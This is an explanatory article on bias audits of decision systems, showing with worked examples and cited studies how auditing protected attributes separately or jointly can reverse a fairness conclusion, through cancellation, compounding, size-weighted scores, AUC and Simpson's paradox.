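# Auditing protected attributes separately or jointly: how the choice of groups can reverse a fairness conclusion

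## What a bias audit compares, and the ways to form the groups

A bias audit tests whether a decision system treats some groups of people worse than others. The system may rank job applications, score loan requests or predict which defendants will reoffend. The auditor sorts people into groups, works out how often each group gets a good result or suffers a mistake, and compares the rates. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer disputed which rates should be compared, but neither side questioned the groups. Auditors also choose how to sort people, and sorting the same people differently can lead to a different conclusion about the same software.

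### From decisions to a verdict

An audit starts from a record of decisions, such as who got an interview, a loan or bail. It also needs each person's protected attributes, meaning characteristics such as sex, race or age on which law or ethics restricts discrimination. Some audits also need outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, to tell correct decisions from mistakes. Hiring audits often have to do without outcomes because an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

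The auditor then chooses the audit unit, the set of people and decisions that go into a single rate, such as "women, all jobs" or "women over 50, this job". The simplest rate is the *selection rate*, the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. If 30 of 100 women get an interview, their selection rate is 30%.

If the data include actual outcomes, the auditor can count mistakes instead. The *false positive rate* is, of the people who lack a trait, the share whom the model flags as having it. If a fraud detector flags 30 of 200 honest claimants, its false positive rate is 15%. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, write such rates in one general form, P(E₁ | E₂, Z = i), the probability of a result E₁ for people in group i, given some further fact E₂ about them. The formula gives the selection rate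 when E₁ is "gets an interview" and E₂ is left out, and the false positive rate when E₁ is "is flagged" and E₂ is "is honest".

To compare groups, the auditor has to reduce several rates to one number. The *gap* is the highest group value minus the lowest, so selection rates of 50% for men and 30% for women give a gap of 20 percentage points. With five groups, an auditor could instead add up the differences between all ten pairs. Duong and Conrad follow earlier work by Indrė Žliobaitė, who advocates taking only the largest difference, based partly on discussions with legal experts.

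The *impact ratio* divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Here women's ratio is 30/50, or 0.6. The gap and the ratio can rank two cases in opposite order. Selection rates of 2% and 4% differ by 2 points and give a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 80% and 90% differ by 10 points and give a ratio of 0.89.

An auditor needs a threshold to decide whether a disparity counts as evidence of bias. The best-known threshold, the *four-fifths rule*, comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published in 1978. According to the EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.6 would therefore generally count as evidence, while a ratio of 42/50, or 0.84, would not. The rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count if it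 is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The guidelines may be rescinded. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed references to them from its hiring regulations, after the Justice Department concluded in a June 9, 2026 opinion that they are unlawful. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the EEOC's guidance has gone to the White House for review.

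### One set of applicants, three groupings

Consider twelve invented applicants for one job. A model decides whom to invite for interview.

| Applicant | Sex | Age | Weekly hours sought | Months out of work | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | Under 50 | 38 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | Woman | Under 50 | 20 | 30 | No |
| 3 | Woman | Under 50 | 16 | 26 | No |
| 4 | Woman | 50 or over | 20 | 24 | Yes |
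| 5 | Woman | 50 or over | 40 | 1 | No |
| 6 | Woman | 50 or over | 36 | 3 | No |
| 7 | Man | Under 50 | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | Man | Under 50 | 40 | 2 | Yes |
| 9 | Man | Under 50 | 38 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 | Man | 50 or over | 20 | 28 | No |
| 11 | Man | 50 or over | 18 | 36 | No |
| 12 | Man | 50 or over | 40 | 3 | No |

A *per-attribute audit*, also called marginal, examines one protected attribute at a time. It compares the six women with the six men, then the six younger applicants with the six older ones. Each applicant appears once in each comparison. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, standard fairness analyses use a small, fixed set of groups, typically defined by a single demographic attribute.

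A *joint audit*, also called an intersectional audit, forms groups from combinations of attributes. Each combination is a *cell*. Sex and age together make four cells of three applicants each. Cells can be narrower, such as "white women older than 60", an example from *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026).

The auditor can also use a clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar records without using any named attribute. Given hours sought and months out of work, it would probably split these applicants into two groups. Applicants 2, 3, 4, 10 and 11 want part-time hours and have been out of work for two years or more, while the other seven want full-time hours and worked recently. The first *cluster* includes women and men, younger and older people, and the table has no column for it.

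The same twelve decisions produce these selection rates:

| Grouping | Group | Invited | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | Women | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| | Men | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| By age | Under 50 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| | 50 or over | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Joint | Women under 50 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| | Women 50 or over | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| | Men under 50 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| | Men 50 or over | 0 of 3 | 0% |
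| Clusters | Part-time, long out of work | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| | Full-time, recently employed | 4 of 7 | 57% |

The gap is 17 points by sex, 50 by age, 100 across the cells and 37 between the clusters. A per-attribute audit yields one gap for each attribute, and the auditor has to decide how to combine them. Duong and Conrad allow any summary and use the largest gap in their worked example, which here would be 50. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, but the arithmetic is the same for three thousand. New York City's rule for automated hiring tools requires both per-attribute and joint audits. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) calls for selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and according to the National Law Review, the required impact ratios also cover combinations of the two.

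The number of joint groups grows quickly as attributes are added. If an auditor records 2 sexes, 5 racial groups and 4 age bands, there are 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 separate groups but 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 joint groups, or cells. The number of possible comparisons grows even faster, from 17 pairs of groups within the separate attributes to 780 pairs of cells. If 1,000 applicants were spread evenly, each racial group would have 200 members and each cell would have 25. Adding another yes-or-no attribute, such as disability, adds 2 separate groups and doubles the number of cells to 80. Real applicants are not spread evenly, so some cells may be empty. Duong and Conrad leave out empty cells because a rate is undefined for a group with no members.

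An auditor can also cross the attributes two at a time. In the same example, that gives 10 cells of sex and race, 8 of sex and age, and 20 of race and age, or 38 in all, with every applicant in three of them. Pairing produces only slightly fewer cells than full crossing with three attributes but far fewer with six, because the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of attributes, while full crossing multiplies the cells with each added attribute. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) crossed attributes in pairs for 10,000 invented Indian personas, short descriptions of people with six identity attributes each. This gave 738 cells with at least 50 personas. Another 47 cells, all combinations of caste and socioeconomic status, were too small to test.

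### Comparing groups and changing features

"Joint analysis" can also mean a different procedure, in which the auditor edits the protected features in one person's record and runs the model again. For example, the model rejected applicant 10, a man over 50. The auditor can change his record to that of a woman over 50, or of a man under 50, and see whether either change alone alters the decision. Changing both features gives the record of a woman under 50 who, like applicant 10, wants 20 hours a week and has been out of work for 28 months. This test doesn't compare groups; it measures how the model responds to the protected features when everything else about a person stays fixed.

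*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) states the usual standard for such tests. A system violates individual fairness if two inputs that differ only in protected attributes lead to significantly different outcomes. (The clusters in that title are clusters of outputs, which the model gives to altered copies of one input. They are not groups of similar people.)

A model can pass this test and still fail a group comparison. Suppose a second model never reads sex or age and invites everyone who has been out of work for less than a year. Editing an applicant's sex or age never changes its decision. Yet among the twelve applicants, it invites 3 of 6 women and 4 of 6 men, an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below four-fifths. If an auditor reports only that a "joint analysis" found no problem, readers can't tell whether the analysis tested the effect of editing these attributes or compared invitation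 rates between groups.

Rahul and colleagues ran both procedures on the same language models. The models rated each persona on questionnaires about traits such as anxiety and empathy, and for the group comparison the researchers compared the average ratings in each of the 738 cells. In a real population, such averages would mix the effect of a label with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it, such as poverty. To avoid this, they assigned the attributes almost independently of one another. Their results therefore describe how models treat labels, but not how bias affects India's actual population. For the other procedure, they changed two identity labels on individual personas, separately and together.

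Both procedures produced the largest finding, an *interaction* between gender identity and sexual orientation in all 13 openly available models. An interaction means that the combined effect of two attributes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Changing the labels also revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The group comparison missed it because the relevant groups had too little data to test.

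### Three kinds of reversal

A *reversal* is a change of conclusion caused only by the choice of audit unit, with the model, data, metric and threshold held fixed. Switching from the gap to the impact ratio may also change the conclusion, but that is a disagreement between metrics. Laura Hattam of the University of Bath analysed one dataset by gender, by race and by the two together, and found that the fairness results depended largely on which features she chose.

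In the simplest reversal, a system passes when protected attributes are audited separately but fails when they are audited jointly. Duong and Conrad construct a table of four people in which the gap is 0 by age and 0 by sex, but 1, the maximum, across the four combinations of age and sex. A system can also fail the separate audit and pass the joint one.

Auditing attributes jointly sometimes leaves the verdict unchanged but changes which group fares worst. When the twelve applicants are grouped by sex, 33% of women and 50% of men get interviews, and the impact ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule. The model also fails the joint audit, but the worst-off group is now men aged 50 or over, none of whom got an interview. An employer would therefore set out to help women after the audit by sex, but would start with older men after the joint audit.

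The remaining kind matters to anyone choosing between models. Suppose model A has a gap of 2 points by sex and 30 points across groups defined by both sex and age, while model B has gaps of 6 and 10 points. Model A looks fairer in the audit by sex, but model B looks fairer in the joint audit. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked for such changes of rank among ten language models. The study took existing fairness tests that mention one attribute and added others to the same items, so that "female employee" might become "older female employee". This is the feature-changing procedure applied to test questions instead of applicants. The models' rankings often changed.

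In one task used by Zhang and colleagues, a model has to recognise whether a text contains bias or stereotypes. Its F1 score, from 0 to 1, is higher when it catches more of the biased texts and raises fewer false alarms, so "fairer" here means better at spotting bias. On items about gender alone, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 0.692 and GPT-5-mini 0.653. LLaMA still scored higher when "White" was added to the descriptions of people in those items, 0.764 to 0.700, but GPT-5-mini scored higher when "Black" was added, 0.801 to 0.751.

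## How fair results for each attribute can hide unfair treatment of combinations

A model that passes separate audits by sex and by race can fail the joint audit in two ways. With *cancellation*, the model favours one part of a group and disfavours another, so the group's average looks normal. With *compounding*, the disadvantage associated with each attribute is small enough to pass, but the combined disadvantage for people with both is too large. Compounding produces small disparities in the separate audits, but cancellation may produce none.

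### Cancellation

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) contains the standard example. Half of a population is black and half white, half is male and half female, and race and gender are independent, so all four combinations are equally common. A classifier gives a positive label to every black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. The positive rate is therefore 50% for men, women, black people and white people, and the gap is 0 for each attribute. But the rate is 100% for black men and white women and 0% for black women and white men, which is the largest gap possible.

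The example also applies to error rates. If the true outcomes are coin flips unrelated to race or gender, the classifier's false positive rate is 50% in each of the four broad groups, but either 0% or 100% in each combination of race and gender. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern *fairness gerrymandering*, after the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party, though they note that it can also arise by accident.

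A much milder pattern is enough to reverse a verdict. Suppose 100 people from each cell apply for a job, and a model selects them at these rates:

| | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Women | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1 by sex and 1 by race. Across combinations of sex and race, it is 40/60, or 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. Black women and white men have the lower selection rate, but an audit that checks each attribute separately does not report results for either group.

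Splitting each cell's rate into four parts shows why the averages look fair:

cell rate = overall mean + effect of sex + effect of race + interaction

The effect of being a man is the men's rate minus the overall mean, and the other effects work the same way. The interaction is what remains of a combined group's rate after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. The overall mean is 50, and the effects of being black and of being a man are both 0. Black men's actual rate is 60, so their interaction is +10 points. For white men it is −10.

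With cells of equal size, the interactions in each row and column must add up to zero, because any surplus would shift that group's average and so count as part of the group's effect. When an auditor averages the two cells of men, the +10 and −10 cancel, as do the two effects of race, leaving the overall mean plus the effect of being a man. The per-attribute rates would be the same whether the interaction was 1 point or 50.

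A small interaction can be enough to fail the four-fifths rule. If every per-attribute rate equals the overall mean *m*, the cells have rates of *m* + *g* and *m* − *g*, where *g* is the size of the interaction. The ratio of these rates drops below 0.8 once *g* exceeds one-ninth of *m*. At a mean of 50%, this threshold is about 5.6 points. If an employer accepts 9% of applicants, it is 1 point.

When the cells differ in size, the averages reflect some of the interaction, but not in a helpful way. If the four rates in the table stay the same but 300 black men apply, with 100 people in each of the other cells, the selection rate becomes 55% for men and 50% for women, an impact ratio of 0.91. The audit by sex passes with a slight advantage for men, although white women are selected at 60% and white men at 40%.

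Auditing every pair of attributes can still miss unfair treatment of combinations of three. Suppose a model selects people who have either none or exactly two of three traits (being a woman, being black, being over 50), and all eight combinations are equally common. The selection rate is 50% for every group defined by one attribute. It is also 50% for every group defined by two, because selection then depends on the third. Black women, for example, are selected if they are 50 or younger and rejected if they are over 50. The rates of 0% and 100% appear only when the audit crosses all three attributes.

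### Compounding

Here are four equal cells with a different pattern:

| | White | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 51% | 55.5% |
| Women | 51% | 43% | 47% |
| All | 55.5% | 47% | 51.25% |

The impact ratio is 47/55.5, or 0.85, both by sex and by race, so the model passes both audits. But the ratio for black women compared with white men is 43/60, or 0.72, which fails. This gap comes mostly from two disadvantages adding together, not from opposite effects cancelling in the averages. The effects of being a woman and of being black are −4.25 points each, which together predict a rate of 42.75% for black women. Their actual rate is 43%, so the interaction is only 0.25 points.

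The combined ratio is roughly the product of the two separate ratios, here 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. When ratios multiply this way, two attributes with equal ratios from 0.80 to 0.89 will each meet a 0.80 threshold but fail it jointly. With three attributes, even ratios of 0.92 are too low, because 0.92 cubed is 0.78. An auditor who records the ratios, and not just whether each attribute passed, can see that a joint failure is likely.

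An employer would also need a different remedy for each table. Removing the differences by sex and by race would remove nearly all of the difference between cells in the compounding table, but the cancellation table has no difference by sex or race to remove.

Both patterns are called "intersectional bias", which causes confusion. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, whose work gave the field the idea of intersectionality, wrote of an experience "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Taken as a statistical claim, this describes an interaction. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) defines intersectional unfairness as the influence of interactions alone, using sensitivity analysis, a set of methods for dividing the variation in a model's output among its inputs. Interaction accounts for all the variance between cells in the cancellation table, but only about 0.2% in the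 compounding table. By this definition, the compounding model has almost no intersectional unfairness, although it selects black women at 0.72 times the rate of white men. The paper notes that applications usually need both kinds of fairness, and recommends the total Sobol' index, which covers both by counting the variation an attribute causes alone and in combination with others.

Many audits of language models instead report an intersectional effect whenever a combination fares worse than each of its attributes alone. Black women in the compounding table meet this criterion, with a rate of 43% against 47% for all women and 47% for all black applicants, even though there is almost no interaction. To measure how often the criterion finds interactions that don't exist, Rahul and colleagues built 150 synthetic datasets in which attributes had separate effects but no interaction. The criterion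 flagged an average of 66 of the 738 cells in each dataset, while a method that compared each cell with the sum of its separate effects flagged an average of 0.09.

The usual criterion flagged 7.1% of cells in the real answers of 13 open models, and the additive comparison flagged 3.0%. Only about nine cells per model were flagged by both. The usual criterion also misses real interactions, especially when the separate effects point in opposite directions. Even after Rahul and colleagues corrected its false alarms, it detected 32% of the interactions they had planted, compared with 84% for their own method. Fairness metrics for classifiers have a similar weakness. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera found that these metrics respond more to added effects than to interaction.

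The employer's model in the compounding example should still fail a joint audit. But that failure alone isn't evidence that the model treats black women differently from what its treatment of women and of black applicants would predict.

### What separate results can guarantee

Without further assumptions, per-attribute results guarantee very little about cells. They fix certain averages across cells, and Kearns and colleagues' example shows that these averages can be equal even when the rates in individual cells are 0% and 100%. Molina and Loiseau's *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, from the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, works out what an auditor would need to assume to conclude more about cells from per-attribute results.

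Molina and Loiseau score the unfairness between two groups as the logarithm of the ratio of their rates, ignoring the sign. Equal rates score 0, and an impact ratio of 0.8 scores 0.22. Because the score is a logarithm, if the ratios for sex and race multiply, their scores add. Molina and Loiseau prove that the worst score between any two combinations of attributes is at most the sum of each attribute's worst score, if the attributes are independent of one another both among all the people audited and among the people who received the same decision.

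The reason is Bayes' rule. Under these conditions, the share of black women is the share of women times the share of black people, both in the whole pool and among those selected. It follows that

P(selected | black woman) = P(selected | woman) × P(selected | black) / P(selected)

For the compounding table this gives 47% × 47% / 51.25%, or 43.1%, very close to the actual 43%. For the cancellation table it gives 50%, but the actual rate is 40%. Sex and race are independent among the applicants in that table, since all four cells have the same number of applicants. But they are related among the people selected, where 60% of the men and 40% of the women are black. An auditor who checks only that the attributes are unrelated in the applicant pool would miss that relationship.

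With yes-or-no decisions, both conditions can hold exactly only if at most one attribute affects the outcome. Suppose women and black applicants are both rarer among the selected than among the rejected. Even if sex and race are unrelated within each of those two pools, they become related when the pools are merged. The compounding table comes close to meeting the conditions but can't meet them fully. Molina and Loiseau say the conditions are too strong to expect in practice.

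Their main theorem therefore allows dependence and charges a penalty for it. It also gives up on covering every pair of cells. Instead, it considers a decision drawn at random and two people drawn at random from those who received it, and compares how often their cells receive that decision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the score is no higher than

sum of the per-attribute scores + 2√2 × s* / √δ

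The term s* measures how strongly the attributes depend on each other, either directly or through the decisions. It is 0 when both independence conditions hold. An auditor can estimate it from the whole sample, without needing many people in every cell.

The resulting guarantee is too weak to justify clearing a model. In the cancellation table, the per-attribute scores are 0 and s* is about 0.20. If the auditor accepts a 10% chance of exceeding the bound, the penalty is about 1.78, which corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.17. The theorem therefore guarantees a ratio of at least 0.17 in 90% of comparisons, while the worst ratio in the table is 0.67.

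Molina and Loiseau trained a model to predict poverty from 2.5 million records of the 1990 US census and examined 12 sets of eight protected attributes. Their bounds were also loose, far above the true values. Adding up the per-attribute scores, with no penalty, came reasonably close on average, so the sum may serve as an estimate, though it has no guarantee of accuracy.

The estimate can also fail completely. Another test used random outcomes for combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes. Each per-attribute rate is an average over 512 of these combinations, so their differences largely cancel and the rates are all near one half. The estimated unfairness is therefore close to 0, however much the combinations differ.

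As a compromise, Molina and Loiseau merge some attributes and leave others separate. For example, an auditor with enough data might treat sex and race as one combined attribute and add its score to the score for disability. Their procedure picks the merger that most reduces s*, checks that every merged group still has data, and repeats until any further merger would leave a group empty. This procedure improved the estimates on the census data.

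### Cancellation in trained models

Kearns and colleagues built their classifier deliberately, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces anything similar. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, using models that predicted violent crime, bar exam results, student performance and income on four datasets. They trained classifiers to have nearly equal false positive rates across groups for each protected attribute separately, then searched for combinations of attributes with unusual rates, giving more weight to larger groups. The classifiers often failed this second check.

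Because training kept differences by single attributes close to zero, compounding probably explains little of the unfairness that remained. A constraint on averages lets a training algorithm offset errors in one cell against errors in another. The study shows that this pattern arises without anyone planning it. It does not show how large the pattern would be among new applicants, because the datasets were small (396 to 2,053 records) and the researchers measured unfairness on the same records they used for training.

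In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) compared the average error of regression models by race, first for everyone and then within each sex. Regression models predict a quantity instead of a yes or no, so unfairness here means larger errors for some groups. The researchers trained a standard model on 80% of each of three datasets and tested it on the remaining 20%. The datasets were LSAC, on law students; NLSY, a US labour survey; and the COMPAS records that ProPublica published.

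| Dataset | Predicted quantity | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC | Undergraduate grades | −14.1% | −16.3% | −12.8% |
| NLSY | Income | +26.8% | +48.6% | −3.3% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending risk score | +1.0% | −1.4% | +13.9% |

The figure is positive when errors are larger for the group the study treats as privileged (white people or, in NLSY, people who are neither black nor Hispanic) and negative when errors are larger for everyone else.

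In COMPAS, the model looks almost even when judged by race alone, with a difference of 1%. However, errors are 13.9% larger for white women than for other women, and slightly larger for non-white men than for white men. These differences largely offset each other in the total. In NLSY, the overall difference is 26.8%, but it is nearly twice as large among men and almost absent among women. In LSAC, splitting the results by sex changes little, so an auditor who looked only at race would have reached much the same conclusion.

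The COMPAS result calls for some caution because two of its four groups were small and Germino and colleagues give no margins of error for these comparisons. The two groups had 1,100 and 759 people before the data were split, so the test set held only a few hundred of them. In NLSY, the larger errors for privileged men may partly reflect their higher incomes, since the study measures error in dollars.

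Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, also found that checking one feature at a time missed problems that appeared when they combined race and religion in models of crime rates in Bristol, England. Each of their records describes a ward, a small voting district, rather than a person, so a group is a set of wards with, for instance, a high proportion of Chinese residents. A large error for those wards doesn't show how the model would treat any particular resident.

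### Gaps that show separately and widen together

Joint audits often reveal a larger version of a problem already visible in separate audits. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that detects disease in chest X-rays. They were most concerned about the model labelling sick patients healthy, which can delay treatment, and measured this error as the false positive rate of the label "no finding".

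On MIMIC, a Boston dataset of 357,167 images, this mistake was more common for women, for patients aged 18 to 40 and for black patients. A per-attribute audit would have shown all three differences. The rate was even higher for combinations such as black women. Among women, the rates for those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by about 20 percentage points. Each of these two groups had more than 25,000 images, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

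In a Spanish dataset, the researchers found that the rate of missed diagnoses differed by more than 20 percentage points between the youngest adults and patients over 80 for 45 of the 48 X-ray findings they examined. An audit by age alone would detect these gaps without combining age with sex.

Yang and colleagues also compared the model with three radiologists on 666 images. The model's differences between groups were larger than the radiologists', especially between white men and black women. These results are consistent with the effects of race and sex compounding, but Yang and colleagues did not compare the rate for black women with the sum of the two separate effects, so they can't rule out an additional interaction.

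The best-known joint audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), also found gaps when it looked at each attribute separately. It tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and the systems made more mistakes on women than on men and more on darker than on lighter faces. The joint results showed how heavily the mistakes fell on darker-skinned women, for whom error rates reached 34.7%, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These figures describe products from 2018 and can't be applied to today's software.

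The mix of faces in a test set affects how visible such a problem is. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in one benchmark and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. If women in the first benchmark had the same mix of skin tones, an error rate of 34.7% among darker-skinned women would add only about 7 points to the average for all women. More recently, *CIFA* (2026) audits combinations of demographic attributes with lighting, pose, image quality and background, on the grounds that a demographically balanced test set can still miss failures that occur only in certain conditions.

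In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) used language models to recommend films, jobs and music, and scored each user's top ten recommendations by whether relevant items ranked high. They then grouped the users by one, two or three attributes, such as gender, age and country for music listeners. For one model, GLM-4-9B, they averaged three measures of inequality over all groupings with the same number of attributes, and found that fairness worsened as they used more attributes.

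Inequality was even greater between individual users. One of the measures, the Gini index, is 0 when everyone gets equally good recommendations. For films, it was 0.13 across the groups formed from all three attributes, but 0.71 across individuals. Most of the inequality was within the groups, so even an audit that combined all three attributes would miss it.

Any recommender would probably show part of this rise. A large group's average hides differences within the group, so splitting the group tends to increase measured inequality even though nobody's recommendations change. Small groups also differ by chance. The job data had 523 test users in 36 groups, with a median of seven users per group and some groups of one. The music data provide stronger evidence because they had 16,611 test users in 29 groups, although the smallest group still had only one listener.

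## How a joint audit can clear a model, or name a different victim

Suppose a model selects 50% of men and 30% of women. Splitting both groups by race, age or anything else can't make that difference disappear. The women's selection rate is an average of the rates in the cells that contain women, weighted by the number of women in each:

rate for women = sum over cells of (cell's share of all women × cell's rate)

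An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so at least one cell of women has a rate of 30% or less. By the same reasoning, at least one cell of men has a rate of 50% or more. The gap across cells is therefore at least 20 points, and the impact ratio is at most 0.6. A model that fails the four-fifths rule by sex must also fail it when the auditor compares all the cells.

This limit applies to any metric that divides one count of people by another. For the false positive rate, each cell's weight is the number of people in it who lack the trait. The limit also assumes complete data. If some applicants didn't state their race, or the auditor drops cells with few people, the remaining cells may no longer average to the rate for all women.

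Even with complete data, a joint audit can clear a model that fails a per-attribute audit. This can happen if the auditor weights groups by size, uses a metric that isn't an average, or compares only cells that share an attribute value, such as women and men of the same age.

### Weighting groups by size

Kearns and colleagues score each group by how far its selection rate is from the overall rate, multiplied by the group's share of the population:

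score = group's share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate|

A group's score is its share of the population multiplied by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. A model passes if no group scores above a chosen limit. Suppose a model selects 60% of men and 40% of women, and the population has equal numbers of each. Each sex is split evenly between two racial groups, which are selected at the same rate. The overall rate is 50%, so every group is 10 points away from it. Men and women each make up half of the population and score 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Each combination of race and sex makes up a quarter and scores 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. With a limit of 0.03, the model fails the audit by sex but passes the joint audit, even though the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates is 20 points in both.

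The scores differ because each measures a shortfall in selections as a share of all applicants. Among 1,000 applicants, the model selects 200 of the 500 women, 50 fewer than it would at the overall rate, which gives a score of 0.05. Splitting the women by race divides this shortfall into two of 25, each with a score of 0.025. Adding another yes-or-no attribute that split every cell in half and made no difference to selection would lower each cell's score to 0.0125 without changing any decisions.

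Two recent papers point out that fairness across cells, which they call subgroup fairness, doesn't guarantee fairness for each attribute, which they call marginal fairness. Both papers use size-weighted measures, which explains the apparent conflict with the averaging argument. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two yes-or-no attributes, *a* and *b*, and ten people in each of the four cells. The model makes a positive prediction for nine people in each cell where *a* is 0 and one person in each cell where *a* is 1.

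Every cell scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, while the paper reports a disparity of 0.4 for attribute *a* alone. Part of that fourfold difference comes from a change of scale, because under Kearns and colleagues' formula each value of *a* scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, only twice the score of a cell. The plain gap in rates is 80 points whether the auditor uses the cells or attribute *a*, so an auditor who compared the rates directly would see the same problem in both audits.

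Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) construct a more extreme case in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*. They study algorithms that sort people into clusters, so the decision is which cluster a person is put in. The groups compared are still combinations of protected attributes. In this case there are 256 people, one for each possible combination of eight yes-or-no attributes. An algorithm puts everyone who has the first attribute into one cluster and everyone else into the other.

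The algorithm has segregated people completely by the first attribute. The measure adds up a group's deviations over both clusters, then multiplies the sum by the group's share of the population. The first attribute scores 1/2, but each cell holds only 1/256 of the population, so no cell scores above 1/256. With more attributes and one person per cell, the largest cell score would approach zero while the first attribute's score stayed at 1/2.

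Real data can come close to this situation. Lee and colleagues tested their method on records of 1,994 US communities with 18 yes-or-no attributes. These attributes produced 1,180 non-empty cells, with fewer than two communities per cell on average. They trained one version to reduce unfairness across cells only, and another to reduce it across single attributes and pairs as well. The second version was substantially fairer by single attributes and pairs, but slightly less fair across cells. Kim and colleagues found similarly that when they left single-attribute groups out of a classifier's training, fairness by attribute could suffer even though the cells met the target. They recommend including single attributes, pairs and full cells.

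Without weighting by size, one person could decide the result of the whole audit, because the rate in a one-person cell is either 0% or 100%. Kearns and colleagues note that an auditor can't estimate rates reliably for very small groups and has to be allowed to ignore some of them.

But this protection can hide severe treatment of a small group. If the overall selection rate is 50% and the limit is 0.03, a group that makes up less than 6% of applicants passes even if the model rejects all of its members. A passing score across cells also doesn't rule out a moderate disparity that affects half the population. An auditor can catch the moderate disparity by also scoring the single attributes, but needs the unweighted rates to see what happens in small cells.

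### Metrics that are not averages

Many models produce a score instead of a yes-or-no decision, and auditors often judge them by how well they rank people. The usual metric is *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the trait the model predicts gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

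Suppose a lender's model predicts who will repay a loan, and the data contain four women:

| | Repaid | Did not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Older woman | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Among young women, the one who repaid has the higher score, so the AUC is 1. It is also 1 among older women. Pooling all women gives four pairs of one who repaid and one who didn't. The model ranks three pairs correctly, but it scores the older woman who repaid at 0.3 and the young woman who didn't at 0.8. The AUC for all women is 0.75, lower than for young or older women alone.

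If we add men of both ages, with scores of 0.95 for those who repaid and 0.1 for those who didn't, a joint audit finds an AUC of 1 for all four combinations of age and sex, so there is no gap. An audit by sex finds an AUC of 1 for men and 0.75 for women. An audit by age finds no gap, because the AUC is 1 for both young and older people.

The averaging argument fails because AUC is calculated from pairs of people. Combining two cells creates new pairs, with one person from each, that neither cell's AUC includes. The combined AUC can also be higher than either cell's. Suppose a model gives every young woman a score of 0.9 and every older woman 0.3. The two cells are equally large, and 80% of the young women and 20% of the older women repay. Within each cell all scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5. For women together it is 0.8, because age alone predicts repayment fairly well.

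Which result matters depends on how the lender uses the scores. If it approves everyone above 0.5, it lends to both young women in the table and to neither older woman, so it turns away an older woman who would have repaid. An auditor couldn't see this mistake from the perfect AUCs in the cells. If the lender instead ranked young and older applicants separately and approved the top half of each group, it would make no mistakes with these four women. An auditor could also apply the lender's cut-off and compare error rates. The error rates for women and men are averages of the rates in their cells, so any disparity between women and men would have to appear across the cells too.

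### Comparing women and men of the same age

In this invented example, a model screens 1,000 job applicants:

| | Men selected | Women selected | All selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 240 of 400 (60%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 305 of 500 (61%) |
| Older | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |
| All | 260 of 500 (52%) | 165 of 500 (33%) | 425 of 1,000 (42.5%) |

Women trail men by 19 points overall, and the impact ratio is 33/52, or 0.63, which fails the four-fifths rule. But women lead by 5 points among both young and older applicants. Men are the less selected group within each age band, and the ratios are 0.92 and exactly 0.80, so both comparisons pass. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a difference between two groups disappears or reverses when the data are divided into subgroups, or *strata*.

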